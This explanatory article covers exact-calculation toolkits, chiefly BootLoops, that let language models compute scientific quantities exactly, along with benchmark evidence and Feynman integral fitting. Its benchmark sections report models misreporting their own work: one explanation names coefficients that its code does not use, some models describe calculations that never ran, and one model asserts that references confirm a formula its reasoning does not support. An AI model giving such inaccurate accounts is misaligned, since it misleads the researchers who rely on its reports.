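# Exact-calculation toolkits for language models in science, and the expert's part in choosing the questions

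## What exact calculation means and why language models need programs for it

An exact-calculation toolkit is a set of programs that a language model can run to compute scientific quantities without rounding error, or with a proven limit on it. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models can plan a calculation in physics or statistics and write the code for it, but they are much less reliable at producing the numbers themselves, so the toolkits do that part. The most complete example is BootLoops, which the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz released on October 1, 2026, and ran with Claude on problems from particle physics to public health.

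### How a language model writes a number

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a short run of characters, so a number may take up one token or several. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a high-scoring one and adds it to the text. It produces digits the same way, so the right digit appears only if it scores higher than the wrong ones. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) tracked this inside a model, layer by layer and at successive points in its training, by measuring how much higher the correct digit scored than a competing digit. The paper compares the mature skill to mental arithmetic, where the answer to an easy sum appears without conscious steps.

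This works well for easy sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions and subtractions. Researchers disagree about whether models run something like the schoolbook procedure of adding columns and carrying, or rely on a mix of pattern-matching shortcuts. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that information builds up in an orderly way through the layers of one Llama model, and took this as evidence that the model computes answers rather than recalling them. But even a model that follows the schoolbook procedure can miss a carry.

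*AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), found that every leading model tested added whole numbers less accurately as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first is misalignment, such as adding the hundreds of one number to the thousands of the other. This often results from the way the software splits numbers into tokens. If it splits them into threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456, 7 and 12345678 becomes 123, 456, 78, so the columns no longer match. The second is a failed carry, and these failures looked largely random and independent of one another. If each carry had a 1% chance of failing, a sum with fifty carries would come out right only about 60% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all three, and their error rates will differ, but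 even a low rate adds up over a calculation with millions of steps.

Multiplication is harder to predict. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may get 47 × 36 right and then fail on 89 × 67, though both are products of two-digit numbers. The wrong answers can also look right. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested several small models on 16,991 multiplication problems. In the small Qwen models, wrong digits toward the right-hand end of the answer mostly had the same parity as the true digits, while wrong digits toward the left tended to be off by one. A model with this pattern of errors might give 89 × 67 as 5,961 instead of 5,963. The wrong answer has the right length, starts with the right digits and is correctly odd, so a reader who glances at it will not notice the error.

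In a long derivation, one such slip spreads to later steps, because the model continues from all the text so far, including its own mistakes, and nothing forces it to go back and check. Harvard Agentic Science, a guide for physicists, says users run into derivations that make a sign error halfway through and continue in the same confident tone. The prose doesn't reveal the error, because writing fluently and getting the digits right are separate skills. Schwartz dealt with this problem at length in early 2026, when Claude took two weeks and more than 110 drafts to produce a theoretical physics paper under his direction. In *Vibe physics*, he called the model impressively capable but sloppy enough that judging its accuracy took an expert.

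A program for adding whole numbers has none of these weaknesses. It applies the same carry rule to the fiftieth column as to the first, and it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. So it makes sense for the model to write the instruction and the program to carry it out.

An agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands, reads their output and decides what to do next. A toolkit is a collection of deterministic programs, with documentation, that an agent can run and extend. Schwartz (2026) describes one in *BootLoops*, and his rule for dividing the work between the model and the programs is that "at no step is the model asked for a digit." A harness is the software through which people operate a language model. The terms overlap, since Schwartz also calls his toolkit a harness, and it can run inside a commercial harness such as OpenAI's Codex.

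### Four forms of an answer

Handing the arithmetic to a program gets rid of the model's slips. It does not make the answer exact, because most scientific programs round their numbers too. A coin is enough to show the difference, and Schwartz uses one as a toy example. Someone tosses it ten times and gets eight heads. How probable was that sequence of tosses if the coin has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand? For a coin that lands heads with probability x, a sequence with eight heads and two tails has probability x⁸(1 − x)². Averaging over all values of x from 0 to 1 means integrating x⁸ − 2x⁹ + x¹⁰, which gives

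1/9 − 1/5 + 1/11.

Ordinary computer arithmetic, called floating-point, keeps a fixed number of digits, usually about sixteen, and rounds at every step. The effect is easier to see with four digits, where the sum becomes 0.1111 − 0.2000 + 0.09091 = 0.00201. The true value begins 0.00202. The inputs were accurate to four digits, but the leading digits cancelled and left the rounding errors behind, so the result is accurate to only two digits, which a reader can't tell from the printed 0.00201 alone.

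An exact fraction avoids the loss because the program stores two whole numbers and never rounds either. With a common denominator, the sum is 55/495 − 99/495 + 45/495, or 1/495. In longer calculations, though, the numerator and denominator can grow to dozens of digits or far more.

A symbolic formula covers a whole family of questions. For k heads in n tosses, the same integral equals k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Eight heads in ten gives 1/495 again, and five heads in ten gives 1/2772. A closed form is an explicit formula like this one, built from a stated list of functions and constants. Computer algebra is software that manipulates formulas by exact rules, without turning them into decimals.

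When a quantity has no convenient fraction or formula, as is often the case, a program can compute a guaranteed interval instead. The program still rounds, but it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. With four digits again, 1/9 lies between 0.1111 and 0.1112 and 1/11 lies between 0.09090 and 0.09091, so the answer must lie between 0.00200 and 0.00211. This interval is less specific than 0.00201, but more useful because it is certain. If the coin is fair, the same sequence has probability 1/1024, or about 0.00098, which lies below the whole interval. Four digits are therefore enough to prove that the tosses were more probable under an unknown bias than under fairness. An interval cannot prove that two quantities are equal, which requires fractions or formulas.

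An exact calculation produces a whole number, a fraction or a formula without rounding, or an interval that provably contains the true value. Floating-point decimals are not exact in this sense, although they are usually accurate and scientists rely on them every day.

Sometimes it fails badly. Muller's recurrence, a standard example in numerical analysis, starts from 2 and −4 and computes each later term from the two before it:

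xₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/xₙ + 3000/(xₙxₙ₋₁).

The next terms are 18.5, about 9.38 and about 7.80, and the sequence converges to 6, with x₁₀₀ equal to 6.000000016 to ten digits. Schwartz got 100 for x₁₀₀ using floating-point arithmetic with 16 digits, and again with 50. Ball arithmetic, which writes each interval as a midpoint and a radius, returned an infinite radius at both settings. That result doesn't give a useful value for x₁₀₀, but it isn't wrong, and it shows that more digits are needed. With 300 digits both methods reached the right value, but only ball arithmetic gave a proof of how many digits to trust.

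### From short programs to scientific toolkits

The idea of having language models write programs instead of doing arithmetic dates from November 2022, when two research groups published closely related methods, program-aided language models and program-of-thoughts prompting. In both, the model turns a question in words into a short piece of code, usually Python, and the computer runs the code to get the answer. For a question about 23 boxes of 48 pens, the model writes 23 * 48 and the computer calculates 1,104. The model can still choose the wrong operation, and running the code won't reveal the mistake.

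A language model that can multiply may still misapply a scientific law, such as Malus's law, which relates the intensity of polarized light to the angle of a filter. In *SCIAGENT*, Ma, Gou and colleagues (2024) therefore gave models libraries of ready-made scientific functions, such as one for Coulomb's law and one for the pressure of a van der Waals gas. Their own agent wrote a general plan, searched the library for functions that fitted it, wrote a solution that could call them, and ran the code. To test the approach, they assembled 856 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance and engineering, with 2,446 functions to choose from.

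GPT-4, then among the strongest models, answered 49.5% of the questions correctly without the library and 66.2% with it. In electrical engineering and computer science, its score more than doubled, from 35.4% to 80.5%. Weaker models gained less, and the score of ToRA-Coder, a small model for mathematical problems, fell from 18.1% to 15.1%. GPT-4 still got a third of the questions wrong with the library, even though the test favored the method by including functions that the researchers had derived from the test questions. A working scientist can't be sure that the right function exists.

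Models have improved a lot since then, but a suitable program can still make a large difference. In *agents in biology*, Luebbert reports that research agents did not collect virus sequences from a public database accurately and reliably until her team gave them a retrieval tool built for the task, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

### BootLoops

Unlike these earlier systems, BootLoops returns exact results or proven bounds wherever the mathematics allows, and its agent adds a new program to the toolkit when a problem needs one it lacks. Schwartz built it because exact methods often exist already, but in a field far from the one that needs them. For instance, techniques from collider physics can compute the quantities that biologists use to compare evolutionary trees. Hardly anyone knows both subjects, but language models are trained on text about both. Schwartz claims only to have gathered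 known methods into working programs that a model can run.

The toolkit handles four kinds of calculation. It finds closed forms for Feynman integrals, which particle physicists use to predict the outcomes of collisions. It computes Bayesian evidence, the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over the hypothesis's unknown parameters, as in the coin example. It lists every possible case of a finite problem and proves that none is missing, or it proves that a formula of a given kind cannot exist. It also redoes floating-point calculations with guaranteed error bounds, including those behind published figures such as the star ratings of Medicare, the US public health insurance program.

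Schwartz set the targets and standards, and Claude ran the calculations. AI also wrote the package, apart from the public programs it builds on. Schwartz names a specific version, Claude Fable 5.1, only as an aid in writing the paper. He credits the calculations to "Claude", so a reader cannot tell which model did what. He takes full responsibility for the contents of the paper and the toolkit. The code is free to use and modify under the MIT license, according to Goodtech's *Cessez d'apprendre Python* (2026), and any capable agent can operate it.

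Anthropic paid for the project and, on the day of the release, published Schwartz's account of how he came to build the toolkit. According to the paper, BootLoops is not an official Anthropic project, and the company does not endorse its results or views. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) disclose in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* that Schwartz worked on that separate project as a contractor for Anthropic. Anthropic sells Claude, and therefore has an interest in seeing it do good science. But the programs are public and deterministic, so a skeptic can check a calculation by rerunning it without Claude.

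Rerunning a calculation helps check whether a toolkit's answer is right. Exact arithmetic removes rounding error, but a program can still contain a bug, and a correct program can start from the wrong data or the wrong model of the world. Each kind of calculation therefore needs its own checks.

Exact calculation also cannot show whether a problem was worth solving. The ratio of the two probabilities in the coin example is exactly 1024/495, or about 2.07 in favor of a biased coin. Statisticians commonly treat a ratio below three as hardly worth mentioning, and knowing it exactly does not strengthen the evidence. Claude's early work with the toolkit had the same shortcoming on a larger scale. Claude found links between Schwartz's methods and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, but Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026) describes them in its opening summary as "often technically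 correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". Schwartz then asked domain experts, who work in the fields concerned, which questions researchers there wanted answered.

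## How the model and the toolkit divide the work, and what tests of this show

In a BootLoops calculation, a person first names the quantity to compute and the standard the answer must meet. The model then runs the programs that do the mathematics, and other programs check the results.

### One calculation from start to finish

Schwartz describes this process most fully for Feynman integrals. Each integral corresponds to a diagram of one way particles can interact, and its value depends on the particles' masses and momenta. For a closed-form solution to a diagram that nobody has solved, Schwartz requires an explicit formula and a program that can evaluate it to any precision. The formula must also agree with an independent calculation to at least thirty digits, at points that were not used to find it.

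The agent first reads the toolkit's instruction files, which explain what each program does, when to use it, what its output means and how to test the answer. It then works out what kind of function the answer is likely to contain. Simple diagrams involve logarithms and related functions, while harder ones involve functions connected with elliptic curves or more complicated geometric shapes. Programs can compute the geometry, but the model reads their output and proposes the family of functions to search.

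One program confirms that the integral matches the diagram, which catches setup mistakes before a long computation begins. A public program called Kira then expresses the thousands, sometimes millions, of related integrals in terms of a small set. Another program writes out a general formula containing every allowed function, each with an unknown coefficient. Known properties of the integral, such as the symmetries of the diagram, reduce the unknowns to between 100 and 1,000. Other programs compute the integral to high precision at chosen points and search for exact coefficients that reproduce those values. The programs share file formats, so each can use the output of the one before. The model reads the results as they come in and chooses the next command.

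Schwartz sorts the programs into nine classes, and those in the ninth only check the other eight. They record where each reference value came from and how precise it is, and they use separate code to confirm the kind of result Kira produces. The toolkit also includes two older public programs for evaluating integrals, pySecDec and FIESTA, because they share no code with the rest. A bug in one program is therefore unlikely to appear in the program that checks it. If no formula passes the final comparison, Schwartz reports what the calculation did establish, such as a value with a proven error bound or a proof that no function of the proposed kind will work.

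### How the toolkit grows

Sometimes the plan calls for an operation that no program in the toolkit can perform. A suitable program may already exist and only need porting to another programming language. SOFIA, a public program that finds where an integral can become singular, ran inside Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system. The BootLoops version translates SOFIA's physics code and uses open libraries for general tasks such as linear algebra. This saves users the cost of a license and lets a model read and change every layer of the program.

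In other cases a program fails partway through a problem. AMFlow.cpp, which computes Feynman integrals numerically, needed a new equation solver to distinguish nearly identical solutions at very high precision. BootLoops keeps the upgraded program as a separate copy, so the original code and license stay intact, and the original developers can adopt the changes if they want.

Some methods existed only as descriptions in papers. In 2009 Shaowei Lin, Bernd Sturmfels and Zhiqiang Xu published an exact method for computing the Bayesian evidence for certain statistical mixtures, and Claude turned it into a program named Mixalot. Where Schwartz found no method, Claude wrote a new tool. For example, public programs could find where an integral is singular, but none used that information to write out the general formula with its unknown coefficients. Two new programs do that. The Feynman integrals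 alone required about a hundred new programs.

Many of these programs turned out to be reusable. For example, Annihilator finds the equations that a Feynman integral obeys, and the same code, unchanged, finds the rules that connect the evidence for one set of DNA data to the evidence for another.

Writing a program does not change a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. When Claude starts a new problem, it benefits from earlier ones only through the programs and documentation they left behind. Unlike with retraining, a different model can use the same programs, and a person can read, test and correct them line by line, which nobody can do with weights. However, every later calculation that uses a faulty program inherits the fault. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends a similar arrangement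 for agents that work for several days, combining persistent memory with test oracles, which check automatically whether an output is right.

The instructions therefore cover how to extend the toolkit as well as how to use it. A model should extend an existing program if it can, instead of writing another. It should test a new routine on cases with known answers before adding it, and try a method on planted instances before using real data. It should also record the source and precision of every reference value. A model can fail to follow these written rules. Some protections are firmer because they are built into the programs. If Baller, the program for ball arithmetic, cannot guarantee the digits that the user asked for, it reports which test failed instead of returning a number.

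### What still depends on the model's judgment

Schwartz writes that "no result rests on the model's judgment." This is true of the digits and nearly true of the Feynman integrals. If the model proposes the wrong family of functions, no formula in that family will match the independent values, so the mistake wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer. Still, the model chooses the method and programs, writes most of the code, and may also write the tests for that code. An independent calculation catches mistakes in this work only if it doesn't make the same ones.

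The coin from the previous section shows how exact calculations can lead to a wrong answer. A particular sequence of ten tosses with eight heads has probability 1/495 if the bias is unknown and 1/1024 if the coin is fair, a ratio of about 2 to 1 in favor of a biased coin. There are 45 such sequences, so the probability of eight heads in any order is 45 times as large in both cases, and the ratio is the same. Suppose the model has the programs compute the probability of any order under an unknown bias, which is 45/495 or 1/11, but the probability of a single sequence under fairness. Both results would be exact, but their ratio would be 1024/11, or about 93 to 1, and computing more digits would not correct it.

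Strong models make mistakes of this kind in practice. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 436 problems from 13 textbooks. The models had to answer each problem with a Python function. The researchers ran it and counted the result as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. GPT-5.5 did best, with 97.6%, and the weakest general-purpose model scored 41.1%.

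One problem asked how emissions spread on a completely overcast night and specified Turner's published coefficients. The models got it right in 2 of 48 attempts. GPT-5.5's explanation named Turner's coefficients, but its calculation used a different set, by Briggs, so a reader who saw only the explanation would have missed the error. DeepSeek-V4-Pro treated the air as stable because it was night, but clouds keep the ground from cooling, so the standard classification puts an overcast night in the neutral class. Python carried out both calculations as written.

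Ran and colleagues also changed one condition in some problems so that the usual method no longer applied. When models had solved the original problem, the weakest still failed the altered version 36% of the time and the strongest 3%. The hardest changes pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range, and models solved only 42% of those problems. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly the wrong number the researchers had predicted. Asking a second model to confirm the first would not have helped there, since both would probably have made the same mistake.

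More rarely, models described calculations that never took place. The researchers confirmed ten such responses, eight from models specialized in climate science and two from a small Qwen model, and found none from the leading models. Anyone can detect this kind of fabrication by running the code, which is a good reason to publish programs along with results. But only someone who knows the right coefficients can tell when a program uses the wrong ones.

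### How much programs improve the answers

Schwartz reports no comparison of Claude with and without BootLoops. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (Snopov and Magai, July 2026), which tested systems with and without SageMath, a free computer algebra system widely used by mathematicians. Snopov and Magai gave 133 research-level problems to fourteen single models and one combination of several models. Each of these fifteen systems tried every problem twice, once without help and once when it could run SageMath and look up documentation, up to fifteen times in all.

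Every system did better with the tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 1.5 points for Kimi K2.7 to 27.8 for Qwen 3.7-Max. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Max | 42.1% | 69.9% | 27.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 38.3% | 55.6% | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.1% | 48.9% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 73.7% | 7.5 |
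| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 75.2% | 7.5 |

For the two strongest models, a gain of 7.5 points means ten more problems solved out of 133. That is a small number for one model, but all fifteen systems improved, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers had selected problems that SageMath could help with, so the gains would probably be smaller across mathematics as a whole. They also caution that some of the improvement may have come from the documentation and the chance to work in several rounds, rather than from SageMath itself.

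The models used the tools very differently. GPT-5.5 and the two Claude Opus models finished more than half of the problems within four rounds. Snopov and Magai suggest that these models mostly worked out an answer first, then used SageMath to check it. Weaker models often used up all fifteen calls searching for an answer. Kimi made 1,421 calls, the second-highest number in the study, but gained the least. Many of its commands failed because they referred to variables from earlier calls, which SageMath did not keep. Grok 4.3 repeatedly wrote code with syntax errors. Four problems were solved only without tools, which suggests that experimenting can also lead a model away from a correct answer.

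The gains also varied by subject. In combinatorics, which often involves listing and counting cases, the average score rose from 41% to 60%. In partial differential equations it rose by only 2.2 points. Group theory remained difficult even though SageMath has extensive functions for it, and no model solved more than 44% of those problems. Eleven problems were too hard for every system, with or without tools, and Snopov and Magai attribute this to a need for theoretical insight that computation doesn't supply.

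One of the solved problems shows how much a model may still have to infer. The task was to find a formula for the torsion order, a whole number that mathematicians assign to a knot, in a family of knots labeled by a number p. SageMath has no command for this, so GPT-5.5 used it to compute a related polynomial for each p from 2 to 6, and then measured the gaps between the polynomial's exponents. The largest gaps were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Using a known connection between these gaps and the torsion order, the model proposed the formula p − 1. SageMath had computed the polynomials exactly, but the model guessed that the pattern in these five cases held for the whole family. It took a proof to establish the formula, because more examples could only have made it more plausible.

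Good documentation may help a model as much as good programs. Cliff Kerr of the Institute for Disease Modeling presented a test of this in *Vibes, meet rigor* (2026), a SciPy conference talk about Starsim, a Python library for simulating the spread of disease. The team wrote an exam on using the library and gave some models extra tools, including searchable documentation and a set of guides that Claude drafted from the Starsim tutorials and the library's developers corrected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70% without the extra tools and 91% with them. With a limit of two minutes per task, the scores were 13% and 65%.

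Kerr concluded that access to tools improved performance more than choosing the best model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher with the tools (78%) than Opus did without them (70%). But scores without tools ranged from 17% for GPT-5 mini to 70% for Opus, a gap of 53 points, while the tools raised Opus's score by 21. The conclusion therefore holds only for a choice between good models. The two OpenAI models were tested only without the tools. The exam and the guides also came from the same documentation, which made the guides especially useful for that exam.

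In one respect, Starsim is a better guide than SageMath to how models use BootLoops. Models have probably seen a lot of SageMath code in training, and eleven of the fifteen systems looked up its documentation no more than ten times in the whole study. They cannot have learned a library released after their training, so they depend on the instruction files to use a new toolkit.

### How much help the strongest models still need

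Models may need less help from programs if they keep improving, and two recent physics tests seem to support this. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gave 39 models 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The problems ranged from hard graduate exercises to early research. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75. The researchers sent the questions directly to the models and don't mention any calculation tools, so the models probably used none.

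The stronger models' remaining errors were often calculation mistakes or familiar choices that did not fit the question. Kimi K3 derived the right formula for one quantity, then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual convention, although the question had specified another. A computer algebra program could prevent some of the calculation mistakes, but it would have carried out Kimi's unnecessary multiplication as instructed.

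Liu and colleagues used another model to check whether the reasoning supported the correct answers. On average, it failed to support about 7% of them, though the rate was much lower for the strongest models. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an expression that simplifies to a constant, then gave the correct formula, which depends on a variable, and added that many references confirmed it. The model may have remembered the formula, as it could for a textbook problem but not for a new one.

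Checking the answers also required judgment. The researchers first used SymPy, a computer algebra library, to test whether each formula equaled the reference. It confirmed 51 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 75 answers (68%). Claude Opus 5 accepted the other 24, often because two correct formulas can look different or use different conventions. BootLoops mostly avoids this problem with Feynman integrals by comparing numerical values instead of formulas.

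The physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues also used numbers to grade their benchmark, a collection of 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results Raju presented in September 2026. By the time the full set was ready a few weeks later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly 90%. Its score then rose to 49 out of 50, because some of the human answers turned out to be wrong. The speed surprised Raju, although the first two figures do not measure the rate of progress exactly, because the set of problems was still growing between them.

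Chandra and colleagues gave each of five agents one try at each problem with web access and one without, changing nothing else. In both conditions, the agent could write and run its own code for numerical and symbolic work, so the scores do not show that strong models can do without programs. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with the web and 46 without it, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. With only one try per problem in each condition, differences of this size may be due to chance. The results suggest that the models had learned much of the physics literature in training.

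Some of the problems would have been practically impossible that way because they require far more arithmetic than a model could reliably write out token by token. One is to calculate how long a model of a black hole takes to reach a stage called the Page time. Its equations have no solution as a formula, so the agent has to write a program to solve them numerically, with special handling near the points where they break down. Another requires simulating air or water flowing over a flat plate.

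The agents did not need a specialized toolkit. They wrote their own scripts on small virtual machines, and GPT-6 Astra's correct answers cost less than $3 each on average. For a well-defined problem with a known method, a strong agent with an ordinary programming language may already be enough. Chandra and colleagues leave open whether a harness designed for science would do better, and their benchmark could show almost no further improvement because one agent already scores 98%.

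BootLoops may therefore be more useful for showing that an answer is right than for finding it. GPT-6 Astra's answers on the physics benchmark could be marked because experts had worked out their own beforehand, and some of those were wrong. A researcher with a new problem has no such answer to compare with. A BootLoops program can return a proven bound, whereas an ordinary script returns a number with no guarantee that its digits are correct. The agent could write such a program from scratch each time, but the researcher would then have to check new code for every problem.

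## Finding formulas for Feynman integrals and testing them on unused points

Physicists need Feynman integrals when they compare a theory of particles with a precise measurement. The electron, for example, behaves like a tiny magnet. In a standard unit, the simplest theory gives the magnet's strength as exactly 1, and diagrams in which the electron emits and reabsorbs other particles add small corrections. The diagram with one closed loop adds about 0.00116. With each further loop the corrections get much smaller and the integrals much harder. The two-loop correction is proportional to a number that begins −0.328479, and its exact formula dates from 1957:

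197/144 + π²/12 + 3ζ(3)/4 − (π² ln 2)/2.

Here ζ(3) is the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + ..., about 1.2020569. The three-loop formula followed in 1996. Stefano Laporta later evaluated the four-loop number to 4,800 digits, but *Empirical determinations of Feynman integrals using integer relation algorithms* (Acres and Broadhurst, 2021) describes one part of it as still under investigation.

The Feynman integral for a particle collision depends on the masses and energies involved, so the answer is a function rather than a single number. According to *Analyticity Bootstrap of Feynman Integrals* (2026), computing these integrals is the core difficulty of precision calculations in collider physics and gravitational-wave physics.

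A diagram has one unknown momentum for each loop, and each momentum has four components, so a three-loop integral runs over twelve variables. No general recipe turns such an integral into a formula, but checking a proposed formula is much easier. The same is true of many ordinary integrals. *Generate, Verify, Refine* (Belyy, Zuriel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of integrating x² ln(1 + x) from 0 to 1. The first candidate, (ln 2)/3 − 5/9, equals −0.325, but the integral is 0.184. The corrected answer, (2 ln 2)/3 − 5/18, has the right value.

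The numerical value of a Feynman integral usually comes from a method called auxiliary-mass flow. It gives the particles in the loops a large extra mass, which makes the integral simple, and then follows a differential equation as the extra mass shrinks to zero. The method can produce hundreds of digits without a formula for the integral.

### From a diagram to a list of possible functions

Schwartz divides the search for a formula into five stages. The fitting in the last two follows an earlier paper he co-wrote, Barrera, Dersy and colleagues (2025), *Analytic Regression of Feynman Integrals from High-Precision Numerical Sampling*. One example in that paper is a one-loop triangle diagram, small enough to follow from beginning to end. The diagram's value depends on a mass m and on a variable x between 0 and 1 that stands for the energy.

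The first stage finds the singularities, the values at which the integral could become infinite or stop varying smoothly. One often occurs at the energy where a collision can first create a new particle. The equations that locate singularities depend only on the diagram, so this stage needs no numerical values of the integral. For the triangle, the program SOFIA returned three expressions, x, 1 + x and 1 − x, which are zero at the possible singularities. Physicists call these expressions letters, because the functions in the answer are built from them.

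The second stage classifies the geometry using a simplified version of the integral called the maximal cut. The cut keeps only the contribution from momenta at which every particle in the loops satisfies the energy equation of a real particle. The remaining equations describe a shape. If the shape is a sphere, the formula contains logarithms and their generalizations, the polylogarithms. If it is an elliptic curve, which is shaped like the surface of a doughnut, or a higher-dimensional shape such as a K3 surface or Calabi–Yau manifold, the formula contains other functions.

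Once the letters and the geometry are known, a program can list every allowed function up to a given weight. A function's weight is roughly the number of successive integrations needed to build it. A logarithm has weight one, and the dilogarithm, Li₂(y) = y + y²/2² + y³/3² + ..., has weight two.

The denominators in this sum are the squares 1, 4, 9 and so on. For the triangle, the list up to weight two has 17 entries, including products with π and the constant π²/6. Lists grow quickly for harder diagrams. One of the paper's two-loop examples has seven letters, which can be arranged in 7⁴ = 2,401 ways at weight four.

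The third stage shortens the list with exact constraints. The formula may be singular only at the points found in the first stage, for instance, and it must have the same symmetries as the diagram. The triangle shows how much a symmetry can do. Its formula turns out to be

x/(m²(1 − x²)) × [−4Li₂(−x) − (ln x)² − π²/3].

Replacing x by 1/x leaves the mass and energy unchanged, so the integral must stay the same. The factor in front of the bracket changes sign, so the bracket must change sign too. If the bracket contains only the three functions shown, in the form a·Li₂(−x) + b·(ln x)² + c·π², then a standard identity for Li₂(−1/x) gives b = a/4 and c = a/12. Only a is left to find, and a = −4 gives the formula. Barrera and colleagues fitted all 17 functions without this shortcut.

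Schwartz says the constraints often determine the answer completely when it contains only polylogarithms. Shortening the list also makes the fit faster. In the fits by Barrera and colleagues, computing time grew roughly as the fourth power of the number of functions, so halving the list made a fit about sixteen times faster.

### Turning decimals into exact coefficients

The fourth stage supplies high-precision values of the integral, and the fifth finds the coefficients with an integer-relation search. This search takes several decimal numbers and looks for whole numbers to multiply them by so that the products add up to zero.

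A simple example is the integral I of (ln x)²/(1 + x) from 0 to 1, which is about 1.803085. Constants that often appear in integrals of this kind include ζ(3), π² ln 2 and (ln 2)³. To search for a relation, a program can multiply I and these three constants by a million, round the results, and put each in its own row with labels that record which number it came from.

| Value × 1,000,000 | I | ζ(3) | π² ln 2 | (ln 2)³ |
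|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,803,085 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,202,057 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6,841,088 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 333,025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program then adds and subtracts whole-number multiples of the rows to make the entries small. Twice the first row minus three times the second gives −1, 2, −3, 0, 0. The −1 is a rounding error, and the labels give the relation 2I = 3ζ(3). This procedure is called lattice reduction. Its classic version is the LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982. Another algorithm, PSLQ, finds the same kind of relation with a different method.

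Any set of numbers has approximate relations if the coefficients can be large enough, so the program needs a way to recognize accidental ones. For n numbers, coefficients up to size H can be combined in roughly Hⁿ ways. The totals span a range about as wide as H, so the one closest to zero is typically about H/Hⁿ away. To match D digits by accident, this distance must be about 10⁻ᴰ, which requires coefficients near 10^(D/(n−1)).

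With four numbers known to thirty digits, accidental relations therefore need coefficients of around ten billion. The search for I returned coefficients of 2 and 3. There are only 2,401 ways to choose four integer coefficients between −3 and 3, and the probability that any of them would match thirty digits by luck is less than one in 10²⁵. If ζ(3) had been missing from the list, the search would have used only three numbers, and any relation it returned would have had coefficients near 10¹⁵, a sign that the list was incomplete.

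With fewer digits, accidental relations are a danger. In 1985 David Broadhurst suspected that a certain six-loop quantity, about 107.711, was a combination of three known constants, but he had too few digits to find the relation. He and Dirk Kreimer found it a decade later. Acres and Broadhurst use this case to show how the result depends on precision. With 11, 12 or 13 digits, the search returns a false relation with coefficients 4, −827, 173 and −460. With 14 or 15 digits, it returns the true one, with coefficients 5, −432, 1044 and −1260. At 16 digits the result is wrong again, because only 14 digits of the quantity were supplied and the program was fitting meaningless digits.

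The false relation looks as plausible as the true one, and the search still returned it after two increases in precision. At 11 digits, accidental coefficients should be around 4,600, so a relation with a coefficient of 827 is weak evidence. Acres and Broadhurst therefore checked the relations they reported with at least 100 more digits than they needed to find them. Schwartz accepts a relation only if its coefficients are far below the accidental size and stay the same at two precisions. The search must also recover a known relation planted as a test.

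The same search can fit functions, because each function becomes a number once x is chosen. The triangle has 17 candidate functions, which with the integral itself makes 18 numbers to relate. Barrera and colleagues found that lattice reduction needed about 11 digits to recover the formula from a single point. This agrees well with the rule for accidental relations, which at 11 digits gives coefficients of about 4, the size of the largest coefficient in the true formula. PSLQ needed about 21 digits on average.

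Using more points reduces the number of digits needed at each point, because the same coefficients must work at all of them. With five points, eight digits were almost always enough, and with twenty points, five digits succeeded in every trial. For a longer list of 1,000 functions, fitting at one point might take 10,000 digits, while 100 points with 100 digits each contain about as much information and are far easier to compute. *Toward the Analytic Bootstrap of Energy Correlators* (2025) points out the same advantage for functions that describe how energy spreads out from a collision.

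Some constants may have no simpler expression. If the search finds no relation with coefficients below a stated size, Schwartz leaves the constant in the formula as an explicit integral, which a program can evaluate to any precision. In other cases the search rules out a class of formulas, as it did for the Watson integral from the theory of random walks.

### The route through differential equations

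Some integrals cannot be fitted in this way. An elliptic curve has two basic quantities, called periods, one for each way around the doughnut, but the maximal cut supplies only one. If an integral mixes the two, a fit with constant coefficients provably cannot match it at every energy. Schwartz checks for this before computing any samples and uses another method for such integrals.

That route starts from the small set of integrals left after Kira's reduction. These integrals obey linear differential equations that describe how they change with the masses and energies. If their exact values are known at one point, solving the equations gives them everywhere else. That point is often one where the integrals simplify, such as zero energy.

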